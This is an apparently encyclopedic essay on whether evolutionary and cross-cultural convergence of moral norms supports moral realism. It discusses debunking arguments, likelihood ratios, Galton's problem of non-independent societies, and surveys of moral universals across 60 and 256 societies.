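# Evolutionary convergence of moralities as evidence for moral realism

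## Moral realism, natural selection and the argument from convergence

The argument from convergence belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how anyone could know. It concerns whether similar norms in separate societies, or separate species, are evidence that those norms are true. Astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela agree about how the Earth formed, presumably because they have studied the same planet and the evidence supports one account. People who agree that cruelty is wrong may likewise be responding to a common fact. Alternatively, creatures who live in groups may face much the same problems and repeatedly develop norms that solve them, whether or not those norms are true.

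### What realists and their opponents hold

*Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) divides moral realism into two claims. The first is that people who say, for example, that gratuitous cruelty is wrong purport to report a fact, and do not just express a taste. The second is that there are such facts, so some of these reports are true. Many realists add a third claim, that the facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats this claim as optional, but evolutionary arguments target the view that includes it, and that view is what "moral realism" means in that debate.

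The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people think, but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. A realist thinks the wrongness of cruelty is like the fact that the diamond is carbon, in that it doesn't depend on what people think of it. Morality can still depend on minds in other ways. Cruelty is wrong partly because it causes pain, which is a mental state, but the realist holds that nobody's approval could make it right.

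Realists disagree about what sort of fact this is. Non-naturalists hold that wrongness is neither identical with nor reducible to anything the sciences describe. On their view, a complete scientific account of a boy tormenting a cat, including the nerve signals, would leave out the fact that he is doing wrong. On most versions of the view, moral facts also cause nothing, and the encyclopedia's *Moral Non-Naturalism* notes that this makes it hard to see how people could reliably detect them.

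A naturalist realist thinks that moral facts are natural facts, open to empirical study. The wrongness of gratuitous cruelty might be the fact that it causes suffering for no compensating benefit, or that such behaviour destroys cooperation. The naturalist need not hold that "wrong" *means* either of these things. Water is H2O, but nobody could have learned that by reflecting on the word "water", and some of the naturalists discussed in the encyclopedia's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) expect moral identities to be discoveries of the same sort.

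Anti-realists deny that there are attitude-independent moral truths. Noncognitivists such as A.J. Ayer think that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval and states nothing true or false, as if the speaker had said "Stealing!!" in a special tone of disapproval. Error theorists think the sentence does make an assertion, but an untrue one because there is no such property as wrongness, much as atheists think "God loves you" is untrue because there is no God.

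Constructivists accept that moral claims can be true but deny that their truth is independent of creatures who value things. Sharon Street, quoted by Schwartz and Velasco, says that the truth of a normative claim consists in its "being entailed from within the practical point of view". Constructivists differ over how much that point of view contains. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything must also value humanity in other people or be incoherent, so cruelty towards them is wrong whoever commits it. For Street, the answer depends on what the particular agent already values, which is why Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, calls her definition subjectivist. Her theory allows for a perfectly consistent sadist, who would be a counterexample to Korsgaard's. John Rawls, who introduced the word "constructivism" into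 moral theory in 1980, meant it as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), its place between them is still disputed. Street's version, at least, is anti-realist, since it ties moral truth to what agents value.

### Fitness, selection and common descent

Fitness is expected success in leaving descendants or copies, relative to rivals. Genetic selection occurs when individuals differ in some trait, their offspring tend to inherit the difference, and the difference affects how many offspring survive. Biologists call a trait that spreads because of its useful effects an adaptation. An inclination to look after one's own children before other people's is a plausible example, because parents who had it left more surviving children, who tended to have it too. Even costly help to others can spread this way. The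 encyclopedia's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* lists the usual mechanisms, including help to relatives, who carry many of the same genes, and to partners who later return it.

Genetic selection is slow by historical standards. Suppose that people with some heritable trait leave 10 percent more surviving offspring than everyone else, which is a large advantage, and that, for simplicity, children just take after their parents. The ratio of people with the trait to people without it then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. At that rate, the trait takes about 48 generations, or 1,200 years if a generation lasts 25, to spread from 1 percent of people to 50 percent (a ratio of 1:99 to 1:1). But American attitudes to racial segregation changed within a few decades, and Michael Huemer (2016) points out in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that this was not because a gene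 for racism disappeared from the population in the 1960s.

Norms also pass between people by teaching, imitation and sometimes force. Cultural selection occurs when people copy some norms more than others, and a norm can spread this way without giving anyone more children. A rule of fair dealing might spread because traders who keep it attract partners, or because a neighbouring town envies the results. Chemistry also spreads by teaching, and that is no reason to doubt it. A cultural explanation of a norm therefore doesn't settle why people adopted it. They may have seen that it was right, or they may have had any of many other reasons that involve no moral insight.

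It isn't settled how much of morality either process explains. The general capacity for moral judgment may be an adaptation or a by-product of intelligence that evolved for other uses. In either case, people might reach particular moral conclusions by reflection, as they reach conclusions in physics. *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* leaves all of this open, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the specific evolutionary hypotheses of two leading debunkers, Street and Richard Joyce.

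Similar traits can also have very different histories. Birds and bats both fly, but their last common ancestor did not. Each lineage evolved wings separately, which biologists call convergent evolution. But both wings contain a forelimb with one upper bone, two lower bones and digits, which birds and bats inherited from a common ancestor. The wings are two pieces of evidence about what it takes to fly, but it would be a mistake to count the shared bones twice, because they evolved only once.

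The same distinction applies to norms. Two peoples who both prize hospitality may have developed the norm separately, one may have learned it from the other, or both may have inherited it from a common ancestral society. Their convergence is independent only if neither copying nor common descent explains it. Whether it counts as independent also depends on how one describes the trait, as with the wing. Two societies could invent the same rule separately and still do so because of emotions that all humans inherit.

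### Three things called moral convergence

Writers use "moral convergence" for at least three phenomena, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

One kind of convergence is similarity across evolved lineages. Many animals care for their young, cooperate, and retaliate against those who harm them, and some of these patterns evolved more than once. But these are similarities of behaviour and perhaps of feeling. A worker bee that dies defending the hive is altruistic in the biological sense, which depends only on the effect on others' reproduction, and it need not make any judgment about how it ought to act. *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* reserves "morality" for creatures that guide themselves by such judgments, and on that usage the other animal behaviour is only proto-morality. A realist would most like to find a second lineage that reasons about right and wrong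 and reaches our conclusions. No biologist has found one, so this part of the debate relies on conjecture about what such creatures would think.

Similarity across human cultures is better documented. From an early age, people everywhere seem to distinguish breaking a convention, such as wearing the wrong clothes, from hurting somebody, though some psychologists doubt that the distinction is so clean. People also tend to respond to suffering with concern. Researchers often cite such universals as signs of an evolved moral faculty. A realist can accept this and add that part of the explanation may be that people in different places used their intelligence to recognize that harm really does matter in a way that dress codes do not.

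The remaining phenomenon is change over history in one direction. Huemer's example is the spread of liberal values, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes gratuitous violence. Many countries permitted slavery two centuries ago, and all of them have since made it illegal. Convergence of this kind begins from disagreement. Huemer does not expect early societies to have agreed about morals, any more than they agreed about cosmology, and looks for agreement only after centuries of development. A norm that every society has always had does not support this argument, because it shows no trend. A trend of the last two hundred years is too recent to show much about genetic selection, or about what another species would come to believe.

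### The argument in steps

With "groups" standing for either societies or species, the argument runs as follows.

1. Independent groups reach similar moral norms.
2. Such agreement calls for a common explanation.
3. The best explanation is that the groups detect the same moral truths.
4. So there probably are such truths.

The step to (4) is an inference to the best explanation. Groups cannot detect truths that don't exist, so the conclusion follows if the explanation in (3) is correct. The conclusion includes "probably" because the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be wrong. It supports realism only if the truths are independent of attitudes. A constructivist could accept all four lines by holding that the groups started from similar values and correctly worked out what followed from them.

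Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and its plausibility depends on the kind of convergence. Premise 2 is modest. Groups could have had a great many different norms, so they are unlikely to agree repeatedly by pure chance, but a common explanation could be almost anything, including that they faced similar problems with similar solutions.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. Bernard Williams stated the relevant test in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), in a passage that Hilary Putnam quotes in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. Scientific inquirers should ideally converge on an answer, and the best explanation of their convergence should involve the idea that the answer "represents how things are". Williams thought that ethics, at least at a high level of generality, could not pass this test even if everyone came to agree. The diamond example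 shows that agreement can fail the test, since universal agreement about the diamond's price would not make the price a fact like the diamond's chemistry.

Philosophers have more often used moral disagreement to argue that realism is false. Hassan lists more than a dozen who accept some version of the claim that realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements, meaning disagreements that would survive among rational people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts. If discovering fundamental disagreement would make realism less probable, then by the rules of probability, discovering that there is none must make it more probable. The increase may be tiny, though, and superficially similar norms are weak evidence that there is no fundamental disagreement.

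Three replies to the argument have shaped the debate. Debunkers say that the groups agree because similar norms raised fitness in each, so they would have agreed whatever the moral truth was. This idea underlies both Street's dilemma for realists and the argument that Vavova (2014) reconstructs in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*. Third-factor theorists such as David Enoch grant that moral truths did not cause the beliefs, but say that a further fact, for instance that survival is good, explains why beliefs that promote survival tend to be true. Cooperation naturalists say that moral truths are truths about what makes cooperation work, so pressure to cooperate was also pressure to get morality right. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser argue for this view in a paper that *Morality and evolution 2* (2014) summarises.

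Of these three, only the cooperation naturalist keeps premise 3. The debunker rejects it openly, and the third-factor theorist also gives it up, since on that account nobody detected moral truths. A realist who takes the third-factor route can defend moral beliefs against the debunker but needs some other reason to think realism is true.

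## When agreement counts as evidence of truth

Courts often have to decide whether several people agree because they saw the same thing or for some other reason, and premise 3 raises the same question about societies. Suppose one of the ten people in a police line-up is guilty, and there is no evidence yet about which one. A witness with a poor view will pick the guilty person 40 percent of the time and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. If she picks number 7, there is a 40 percent chance that number 7 is guilty. If a second witness, equally unreliable, picks number 7 without speaking to her, the chance rises to 80 percent, and a third such witness raises it to 96 percent. Mistaken witnesses usually pick different people, so three of them are unlikely to pick the same innocent person.

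If the second witness only repeats what the first one told her, the chance stays at 40 percent. People can also influence each other less directly. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) describes an experiment by Muzafer Sherif in which people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. At first they saw very different movements, but their judgments converged once they had to describe them to the group. Hassan attributes this to fear of standing out. Whatever the reason, their agreement didn't mean that anyone had learned more about the light.

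Witnesses who never meet can be wrong together too. Suppose a newspaper printed number 7's photograph that morning next to a report of the crime, and everyone who saw it will pick number 7 whoever is guilty. The photograph then *screens off* number 7's guilt from the witnesses' choices: once we know about the photograph, his guilt makes no difference to the probability that they pick him. In symbols,

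P(they pick 7 | photograph, 7 guilty) = P(they pick 7 | photograph, 7 innocent).

Number 7 may still be guilty. Perhaps the editor chose the photograph because the police had found his fingerprints. If so, that is evidence against him, but the witnesses add nothing to it, however many of them there are.

Debunkers think that, given the pressure to cooperate, societies are no more likely to adopt a norm if it is true than if it is false. If so, ten societies that never met and share no ancestor could all agree on a norm without giving us any evidence that it is true.

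### A worked example

Statisticians compare two hypotheses by their *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the first is true divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying someone's odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds she should have afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that ten independent societies all adopt a norm of keeping promises. On the *tracking* hypothesis, societies tend to adopt norms because they detect that the norms are true. On the *pressure* hypothesis, they adopt norms that help them cooperate, whether or not the norms are true. On the *drift* hypothesis, chance determines whether each society adopts the norm. The following numbers are illustrative.

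| Hypothesis | Probability that one society adopts the norm | Probability that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Pressure | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Drift | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Each society that adopted the norm multiplies the odds against drift by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, which is strong evidence against drift. But the likelihood ratio between tracking and pressure is exactly 1, and it would still be 1 if a thousand societies had adopted the norm.

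The ratio of 357 also depends on the societies having adopted the norm independently. If seven of them copied it from the other three, the ratio is only 1.8³, or about 6. Societies that share ancestors or neighbours are not independent data points, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem.

Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, sets out the general argument from agreement to realism and notes Sharon Street's objection that evolution more readily explains much of the agreement on basic normative matters. With the numbers above, evolution explains the agreement exactly as well as moral truth does, so the choice between them depends on what else one believes. Enoch says, in discussing disagreement, that an explanation is better if we already had reason to believe in the things it relies on than if we have to introduce them just for that explanation. Tracking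 moral truth will therefore seem a natural explanation of the promise-keeping norm to people who were already realists, and an unnecessary one to everyone else.

To tell the two hypotheses apart, we need a norm that is more probable under one than under the other. Concern for strangers who can never return the favour might be one. Suppose a society adopts it with probability 0.6 under tracking and 0.2 under pressure, and four societies out of five adopt it. Each adoption triples the odds in favour of tracking (0.6/0.2), and the one refusal halves them (0.4/0.8), so the likelihood ratio is 3⁴ × ½, or about 40 to 1. These five societies provide more evidence between the hypotheses than a thousand that agree on promise-keeping. If only one of the five had adopted the norm, the same probabilities would have favoured pressure by about 5 to 1.

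Huemer therefore uses the spread of liberal values as his evidence. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he argues that genes and culture would push people away from these values, so neither can easily explain the spread.

The result depends heavily on the 0.2, though, and nobody knows what that number should be. Someone who helps a stranger in public may get a reputation for kindness and attract partners who *can* repay her. If that raises the probability under pressure from 0.2 to 0.4, the ratio falls from 40 to a little over 3.

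### Which norms are true?

The numbers for tracking also depend on a less obvious assumption, that there really is a duty to keep promises. Societies that track moral truth will probably adopt promise-keeping if the duty exists, but should mostly reject it if it doesn't. Someone who doesn't yet know whether it exists has to average over the two cases. Suppose she thinks each equally probable, and expects tracking societies to adopt a false norm one time in ten. The probability that all ten societies adopt promise-keeping is then about 0.17 under tracking, half of what it was, and pressure is ahead by 2 to 1.

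The same allowance cuts tracking's lead in the case of strangers from about 40 to about 20. If she thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that we owe anything to strangers who can't repay us, the lead falls to about 4. The pressure hypothesis needs no such allowance, because an anthropologist with no moral views could find out whether promise-keeping helps people cooperate.

Stipulating that the norm is true doesn't help the realist. Huemer explains the problem with this kind of move in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, where he discusses whether we are brains in vats. Adding an assumption to a theory to make it fit the evidence raises the probability of the evidence given the theory, but it lowers the theory's prior probability by at least the same ratio. The realist also can't infer which norms are true from which ones societies agree on, because the hypothesis that societies track moral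 truth would then fit any agreement.

So the realist needs a reason other than the agreement to think that particular norms are true. Huemer's reason for accepting liberalism is partly that it is coherent. He contrasts it with "schliberalism", an invented theory on which fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and people may break their promises. Coherence is some evidence of truth, but a warrior code of honour can be coherent too.

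### Agreement and disagreement

Arguments from disagreement have a similar gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that the existence of moral facts alone doesn't seem to predict how much people disagree. There could be moral facts that nobody can discover. To get a prediction, one has to add that people can discover them, as David Wiggins does when he says that a truth "will under favourable circumstances command convergence". Most realists willingly add a claim like this, since they would not be satisfied with a morality that nobody could know.

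It is unclear how much agreement moral realists should expect. Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, defends a version of realism on which ideal agents would agree, but gives reasons to expect disagreement between actual cultures, such as differences in moral development. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, goes further. He argues that if there were mind-independent moral facts, we would expect to find a lot of disagreement, that we don't find much, and that realism is therefore false. If philosophers can object to realism both because people disagree and because they agree, then realism without further assumptions doesn't predict much about how far people will agree.

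Many philosophers think that if moral realism is true, rational and informed people will eventually agree about morality. McGrath denies this in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, and holds that the only convergence claims a realist must accept are trivial ones. Such a claim is trivial if being "rational and informed" includes recognising moral truths, because people who recognise them will agree about them. If it only means reasoning consistently from the non-moral facts, rational and informed people may still disagree. Someone who believes that the universe began last Tuesday, complete with fossils and false memories, can be consistent and accept every present observation. He will never agree with historians about the Roman Empire, but this is no reason to doubt that there are facts about it.

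McGrath's view protects realism from the argument from disagreement, but it could also undermine the argument from agreement. If agreement is no more probable given realism than given anti-realism, it is not evidence for realism. A realist can avoid this result by saying that realism makes agreement more probable without requiring it, much as smoking makes lung cancer more probable although most smokers never get it. But then a lack of agreement must count against realism to some extent.

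Enoch grants that if there is no wide moral agreement, realism lacks support it might have had and is somewhat less plausible as a result. His main argument for realism is that we can't deliberate in good faith about what to do without believing that there are normative truths. That argument doesn't involve explaining agreement, so he isn't very worried.

Hassan quotes Huemer's complaint that anti-realists "can't have it both ways". Huemer argues that if moral divergence would be evidence against realism, convergence must be evidence for it. Hassan disagrees because people can converge for many reasons that have nothing to do with moral truth.

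Hassan goes too far when he says that convergence in itself cannot be evidence for realism, but it may be very weak evidence, depending on how easily people would have come to agree anyway. Suppose that convergence has a probability of 0.99 if realism is true and 0.9 if it is false, because trade, conquest and imitation would lead most people to agree in either case. Convergence then favours realism by only 1.1 to 1. A failure to converge, which has a probability of 0.01 if realism is true and 0.1 if it is false, would favour anti-realism by 10 to 1.

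### How people come to agree

Hassan thinks they would have done so quite easily. He mainly criticises Michael Smith, who argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people are converging on non-obvious moral truths. Hassan replies that people can accept an argument for bad reasons. The speaker may be eloquent or good-looking. The audience may be afraid to dissent, like the people in Sherif's dark room, or may be in no position to object, as colonised peoples often were.

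Smith conceded that argument was only one of the things that ended past disagreements, and Hassan gives examples of other causes. A community may settle on shared norms for the sake of cohesion, much as a football team needs its players to wear the same colour but doesn't much care which. Non-Muslims under Islamic rule had to pay a tax, the jizya, which gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook. Hassan supposes that later generations came to hold sincerely what their ancestors had accepted for convenience. In the tenth century, becoming Christian helped the Danes stay independent when the Germans threatened them.

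The obvious reply is that local stories like these cannot explain a broad trend. If many countries turned against slavery and hardly any moved the other way, it would be a remarkable coincidence for each to have had its own unrelated reason. Hassan answers that one non-moral mechanism could have operated in all of them. His example comes from Nietzsche, who thought that oppressed people come to resent their masters and unconsciously develop values, such as equality and compassion, that protect the weak. Hierarchical societies everywhere produce the same resentment, so these values would appeal to people in all of them. In the terms of the worked example, this resentment would be another shared pressure.

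Hassan argues that the mere possibility of such explanations is enough to undermine Smith's argument, without claiming that Nietzsche was right. But as Enoch remarks, an inference to the best explanation isn't meant to rule out every alternative, so a critic has to offer a better explanation. Nietzsche's story weakens the case for realism only to the extent that it is probable, and Hassan himself quotes Shaun Nichols's observation that we have too many good explanations of this sort and not enough historical evidence to choose between them.

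Hassan also has to explain why his doubts don't extend to science, where people can be eloquent or timid too. Drawing on J.L. Mackie, he answers that scientists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about which experiment would settle it, while people who disagree about morals have no such accepted method. He adds that fear of dissent is an implausible explanation for agreement in a field that values new discoveries. He seems to underestimate that fear, since scientists have careers to protect, but his point about method is good. An experiment can show that an eloquent speaker is wrong, and it is hard to think of anything that does this as reliably in ethics.

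Smith's argument therefore needs historical evidence. David Sobel, quoted by Hassan, says it would have to show that facts, logic and reason did more to produce agreement than "force, guile, and a shared thick moral vocabulary". For slavery, that would mean finding out who changed their minds, what persuaded them, and which governments gave way because the British navy was seizing their ships.

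## Whether moral traditions agree independently

Premise 1 of the argument from convergence requires groups that reached their norms independently. This requirement came up almost as soon as anthropologists began to count customs. In 1888 Edward Tylor read a paper to the Anthropological Institute in London on the marriage and descent rules of some 350 peoples. He had tabulated the rules to find their "adhesions", meaning which customs tend to occur together.

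Tylor's *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889) compared customs among 350 peoples. In 45 of them, or 13 percent, a husband had to avoid his wife's relatives and could not look at or speak to them. About thirty peoples named a father after his child. The Bechuana of southern Africa, for example, called a missionary named Moffat "Ra-Mary", father of Mary. If the two customs were unrelated, about four of the thirty peoples should have had both, but Tylor counted 14. He took such patterns as a sign of "causes acting over the whole range of mankind".

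Francis Galton, one of the founders of modern statistics, was in the audience. He objected that two peoples may share customs because one borrowed them from the other, or because both descend from a people who had them (*Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, printed with the paper in the Institute's journal). Tylor didn't know how many separate cases he had unless he could rule this out.

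This makes a large difference to the statistics. If each of thirty peoples has a 13 percent chance of practising avoidance, the probability that 14 or more do so is about 1 in 150,000. But suppose the thirty peoples in the table form 15 pairs, and in each pair one people copied all its customs from the other. Then there are only 15 independent cases, seven of them with avoidance, and the probability of seven or more by chance is about 1 in 700.

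Galton's problem can be stated exactly. Let H be a hypothesis about why societies adopt some norm. Societies A and B are independent, given H, if

P(B has the norm | A has it, H) = P(B has the norm | H).

The problem arises when the left side is larger because something other than H connects A and B. Suppose H is the hypothesis that societies adopt promise-keeping because they need to cooperate. A and B can both have this need and still be independent, since the need is part of H. But if B learned the norm from A, then B adds little to what we already knew from A.

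### Borrowing, descent and inherited psychology

Borrowing mostly makes neighbouring societies alike, although modern states can copy each other from across the world. Common descent can also make distant societies alike. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) gives the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar languages and customs because one Polynesian population settled both. South American nations resemble Spain and Portugal for a similar reason.

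Societies can also agree because humans share evolved dispositions. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, note that our ancestors lived in social groups for 50 million years, and argue that evolution gave us a range of psychological adaptations for cooperation. In a comment published with their paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom adds that even the youngest babies psychologists can test seem to object to hitting. Suppose explorers found an island people who had met no outsiders for 30,000 years and who condemned unprovoked violence. The islanders couldn't have borrowed this norm from any present-day society, but they would have been born with the same dispositions as everyone else, which evolved before their ancestors separated from other humans.

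Statistical corrections for borrowing and descent don't remove similarity that comes from a disposition all humans inherited. Statisticians discount whatever extra similarity they find between neighbouring or related societies, compared with distant ones, by attributing it to contact or ancestry. An inherited disposition makes all human societies more alike, so this comparison doesn't reveal it. Even if every human society had developed in isolation, together they might count as only one evolutionary trial. A second trial would require minds with a different origin. Language models don't obviously qualify, since they learn from human writing.

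A shared moral faculty isn't a problem for moral realism if it responds to moral truths. Astronomers in Japan and Egypt have inherited the same kind of eyes, and their agreement is still evidence because they would see something else if the sky were different. But moral agreement among people who share a faculty can't show that it responds to moral truths, because a flaw in the faculty could also make them agree.

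Inherited psychology also doesn't determine all of a society's norms, since human societies disagree about many things. Where norms differ, societies can serve as separate trials of what people with human dispositions come to believe in different circumstances. The number of trials therefore depends on the question. Sixty societies might provide sixty trials of how humans respond to living in large towns, but only one trial of whether intelligent social animals come to value fairness, since all sixty are human.

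### How many societies is sixty?

For borrowing and descent, at least, statisticians can estimate how much information dependence destroys. Score each society 1 if it has the norm and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the variance of the scores. If n societies are independent, the variance of their average score is v/n. If instead every pair of societies has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is

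(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent societies that would give an equally precise average. Setting v divided by that number equal to the expression above gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 60 societies and a correlation of 0.1, this is 60/6.9, or about 9.

| Correlation between societies (r) | Effective size of 60 societies | Effective size of 256 societies |
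|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 256 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.1 is weak by the standards of social science, yet it removes most of the information. Adding more societies barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here. In the worked example of promise-keeping, each society that adopted the norm multiplied the odds against drift by 1.8. Sixty independent societies would multiply them by about 2 × 10¹⁵. An effective sample of nine would multiply them by only about 200, which is still good evidence.

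The formula is a simplification, since real correlations are uneven. The Serbs and the Highland Scots share more history with each other than either does with the Yanoama of the Amazon. We therefore learn more from adding a remote society than from adding a neighbouring one, which is the idea behind the oldest remedy for Galton's problem.

### Correcting for relatedness

George Murdock and Douglas White sorted about 1,200 peoples into some 200 clusters of closely related cultures and took at most one people from each. This gave them the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of 186 societies, which anthropologists still use. Spacing the societies out made them more independent of each other, but not fully independent. When Murdock and White tested four traits, they found that similar societies still occurred near each other in groups of three to ten. Discarding most of the world's societies also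 makes a researcher more likely to miss real patterns.

The alternative is to keep the related societies and account for their relatedness in the statistical model. Claessens and colleagues did this for nations. For each pair, they measured the distance between the capitals and how recently the two nations' languages diverged on a family tree of the world's languages. They then fitted models in which nations close in either respect tend to be alike anyway, and checked whether the relationship of interest remained.

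To test how much such controls matter, they simulated 236 nations with two traits that clustered strongly in space but had no effect on each other. An ordinary regression should find a spurious link about 5 percent of the time, but it found one up to 77 percent of the time. Controlling for latitude, a common precaution, left the rate above 50 percent. Controlling for continent left it at 35 percent, and the model that used distances lowered it to 23 percent. When the traits followed linguistic ancestry instead, ordinary regression found a spurious link in up to 36 percent of cases, and the model that used the language tree eliminated these errors.

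Few researchers take even the weaker precautions. Of 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, only four included any analysis that controlled for relatedness. Claessens and colleagues added such controls and reanalysed 12 published correlations. Six were then compatible with no relationship, including two of the six about cultural values.

They also describe an earlier case, in which researchers reported that nations with more infectious disease have distinctive political institutions and attitudes. But nations with similar diseases often have the same neighbours and ancestors, and their politics may come from these rather than from the effects of disease. When other researchers controlled for this, many of the relationships no longer held.

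Phylogenetic methods, which anthropologists took from evolutionary biology, go further and reconstruct when a norm changed. Suppose that eight societies form four pairs, each pair descended from its own recent ancestor, and that four of the eight have a norm of hospitality. If these four make up two neighbouring pairs on the family tree, a single change in their common ancestor could explain all of them. If instead one society in *each* pair has the norm, there must have been at least four changes, because each pair has come to differ since it split. The raw count is four out of eight in both cases. (It takes further evidence to tell whether the four changes were gains or losses.)

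The method has trouble with norms that societies borrow from other branches, because a tree only represents inheritance from ancestors. It has more trouble with norms that every society shares. If all eight societies prize hospitality, there are no changes to count, and the simplest history is that one ancestral society prized it and all its descendants continued to. So a universal norm is the most impressive agreement a realist could ask for, but also the hardest to show to be independent.

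However, common descent explains only where the societies got the norm, not why they all kept it. Suppose that under drift a society has an even chance of losing any given norm in a thousand years. If ten branches separated a thousand years ago, the probability that all ten still have the norm is about 1 in 1,000. Its survival in all ten would be evidence that something other than drift preserved it. But a useful norm would survive just as well as a true one, so its survival again would not help decide between tracking and pressure.

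### Seven norms in 60 societies, and then in 256

The best-known evidence for universal moral norms comes from Curry and colleagues, who think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

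They tested this on 60 societies, using 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources in the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two considered relevant, and all three discussed their differences until they agreed. In 961 of the resulting 962 observations, the behaviour was considered morally good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance, although seven other paragraphs described them as approving of respect for property.

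These results make it hard to believe that moral codes vary without limit. But the coding rules made approval easy to find, since a bare mention of "property rights" counted as approval of respecting property. The categories are also very broad. Curry and colleagues say that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and their list of things owned includes other people. A society that kept slaves and punished anyone who stole them could therefore count as agreeing with one that abolished slavery, even though they disagree about whether people may be owned, which is the question that matters most to a realist like Huemer.

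The 60 societies are a random sample from six world regions, designed to keep dependence between them low, but Curry and colleagues acknowledge that this does not completely solve Galton's problem. Seven of the nine societies from the Pacific region speak Austronesian languages, and all eleven from the region around the Mediterranean are mainly Muslim or Christian. Curry and colleagues found the norms about equally often in every region, which suggests that the norms didn't spread within just one or two. But each region has only nine to eleven societies, so the test could easily have missed a difference. One would also expect equal frequencies if the norms came from a very old common culture or from human nature.

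*How culturally unique are pandemic effects?* reasonably argues that dependence between nations is most harmful when researchers correlate one national trait with another. Curry and colleagues' main result is a count, so spurious correlation is not a concern. Dependence still affects how much we can conclude from a count without counterexamples. Coders found evidence about property in 54 societies, and none disapproved overall of respecting it. If the societies are independent, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of all societies disapprove. If the correlation between them is 0.1, that limit rises to nearly 30 percent. The coders had evidence about fairness from only nine societies, so the limit there would be 28 percent even with complete independence.

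The 0.1 is only an illustration, and a better number can't be estimated from the results, because measuring a correlation requires variation and every society approved. Societies do vary in which norms appear in the record, but that depends partly on how much ethnographers wrote. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven norms in societies with more paragraphs of ethnography. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023), a study of religion and cooperation in 15 cultures, lists systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples among the weaknesses of research with ethnographic databases.

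In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words. They compiled lists of words and phrases for each norm, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, and searched for them in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive had labelled as about ethics. They used the earlier hand coding to work out how many of these words indicated that a norm was present.

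| Norm | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (with generosity in the word counts) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

Word counts are a poor substitute for reading. In the 60 original societies, human coders found family norms in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The computer flagged 579 paragraphs, 469 of them wrongly. It classified about 80 percent of the paragraphs correctly, but labeling every paragraph "absent" would have been correct 94 percent of the time. The method also can't distinguish approval from disapproval, because "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. Alfano and colleagues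 argue that the errors should be similar in both groups of societies, so the true frequencies are probably similar too. This is plausible, but it relies on the hand coding of the original 60.

Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent exceptions. The !Kung of southern Africa attached no value to fighting and admired healers instead. Among the Bedouin, stealing an enemy's cattle was something to be proud of. The researchers interpret these exceptions as conflicts between the seven norms. That may be right for the Bedouin, since raiding took courage, but it is less convincing for the !Kung, who according to their ethnographer had no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity.

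The larger survey does less than the smaller one to account for dependence between societies. It includes every society in the archive with a suitable paragraph, so it loses the spacing between societies that the smaller sample had. Its statistical tests treat paragraphs as the units, even though many paragraphs describe the same society, and don't control for contact or ancestry. If the correlation between societies is 0.1, going from 60 societies to 256 adds about as much information as one independent society would.

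### Borrowing a norm on its merits

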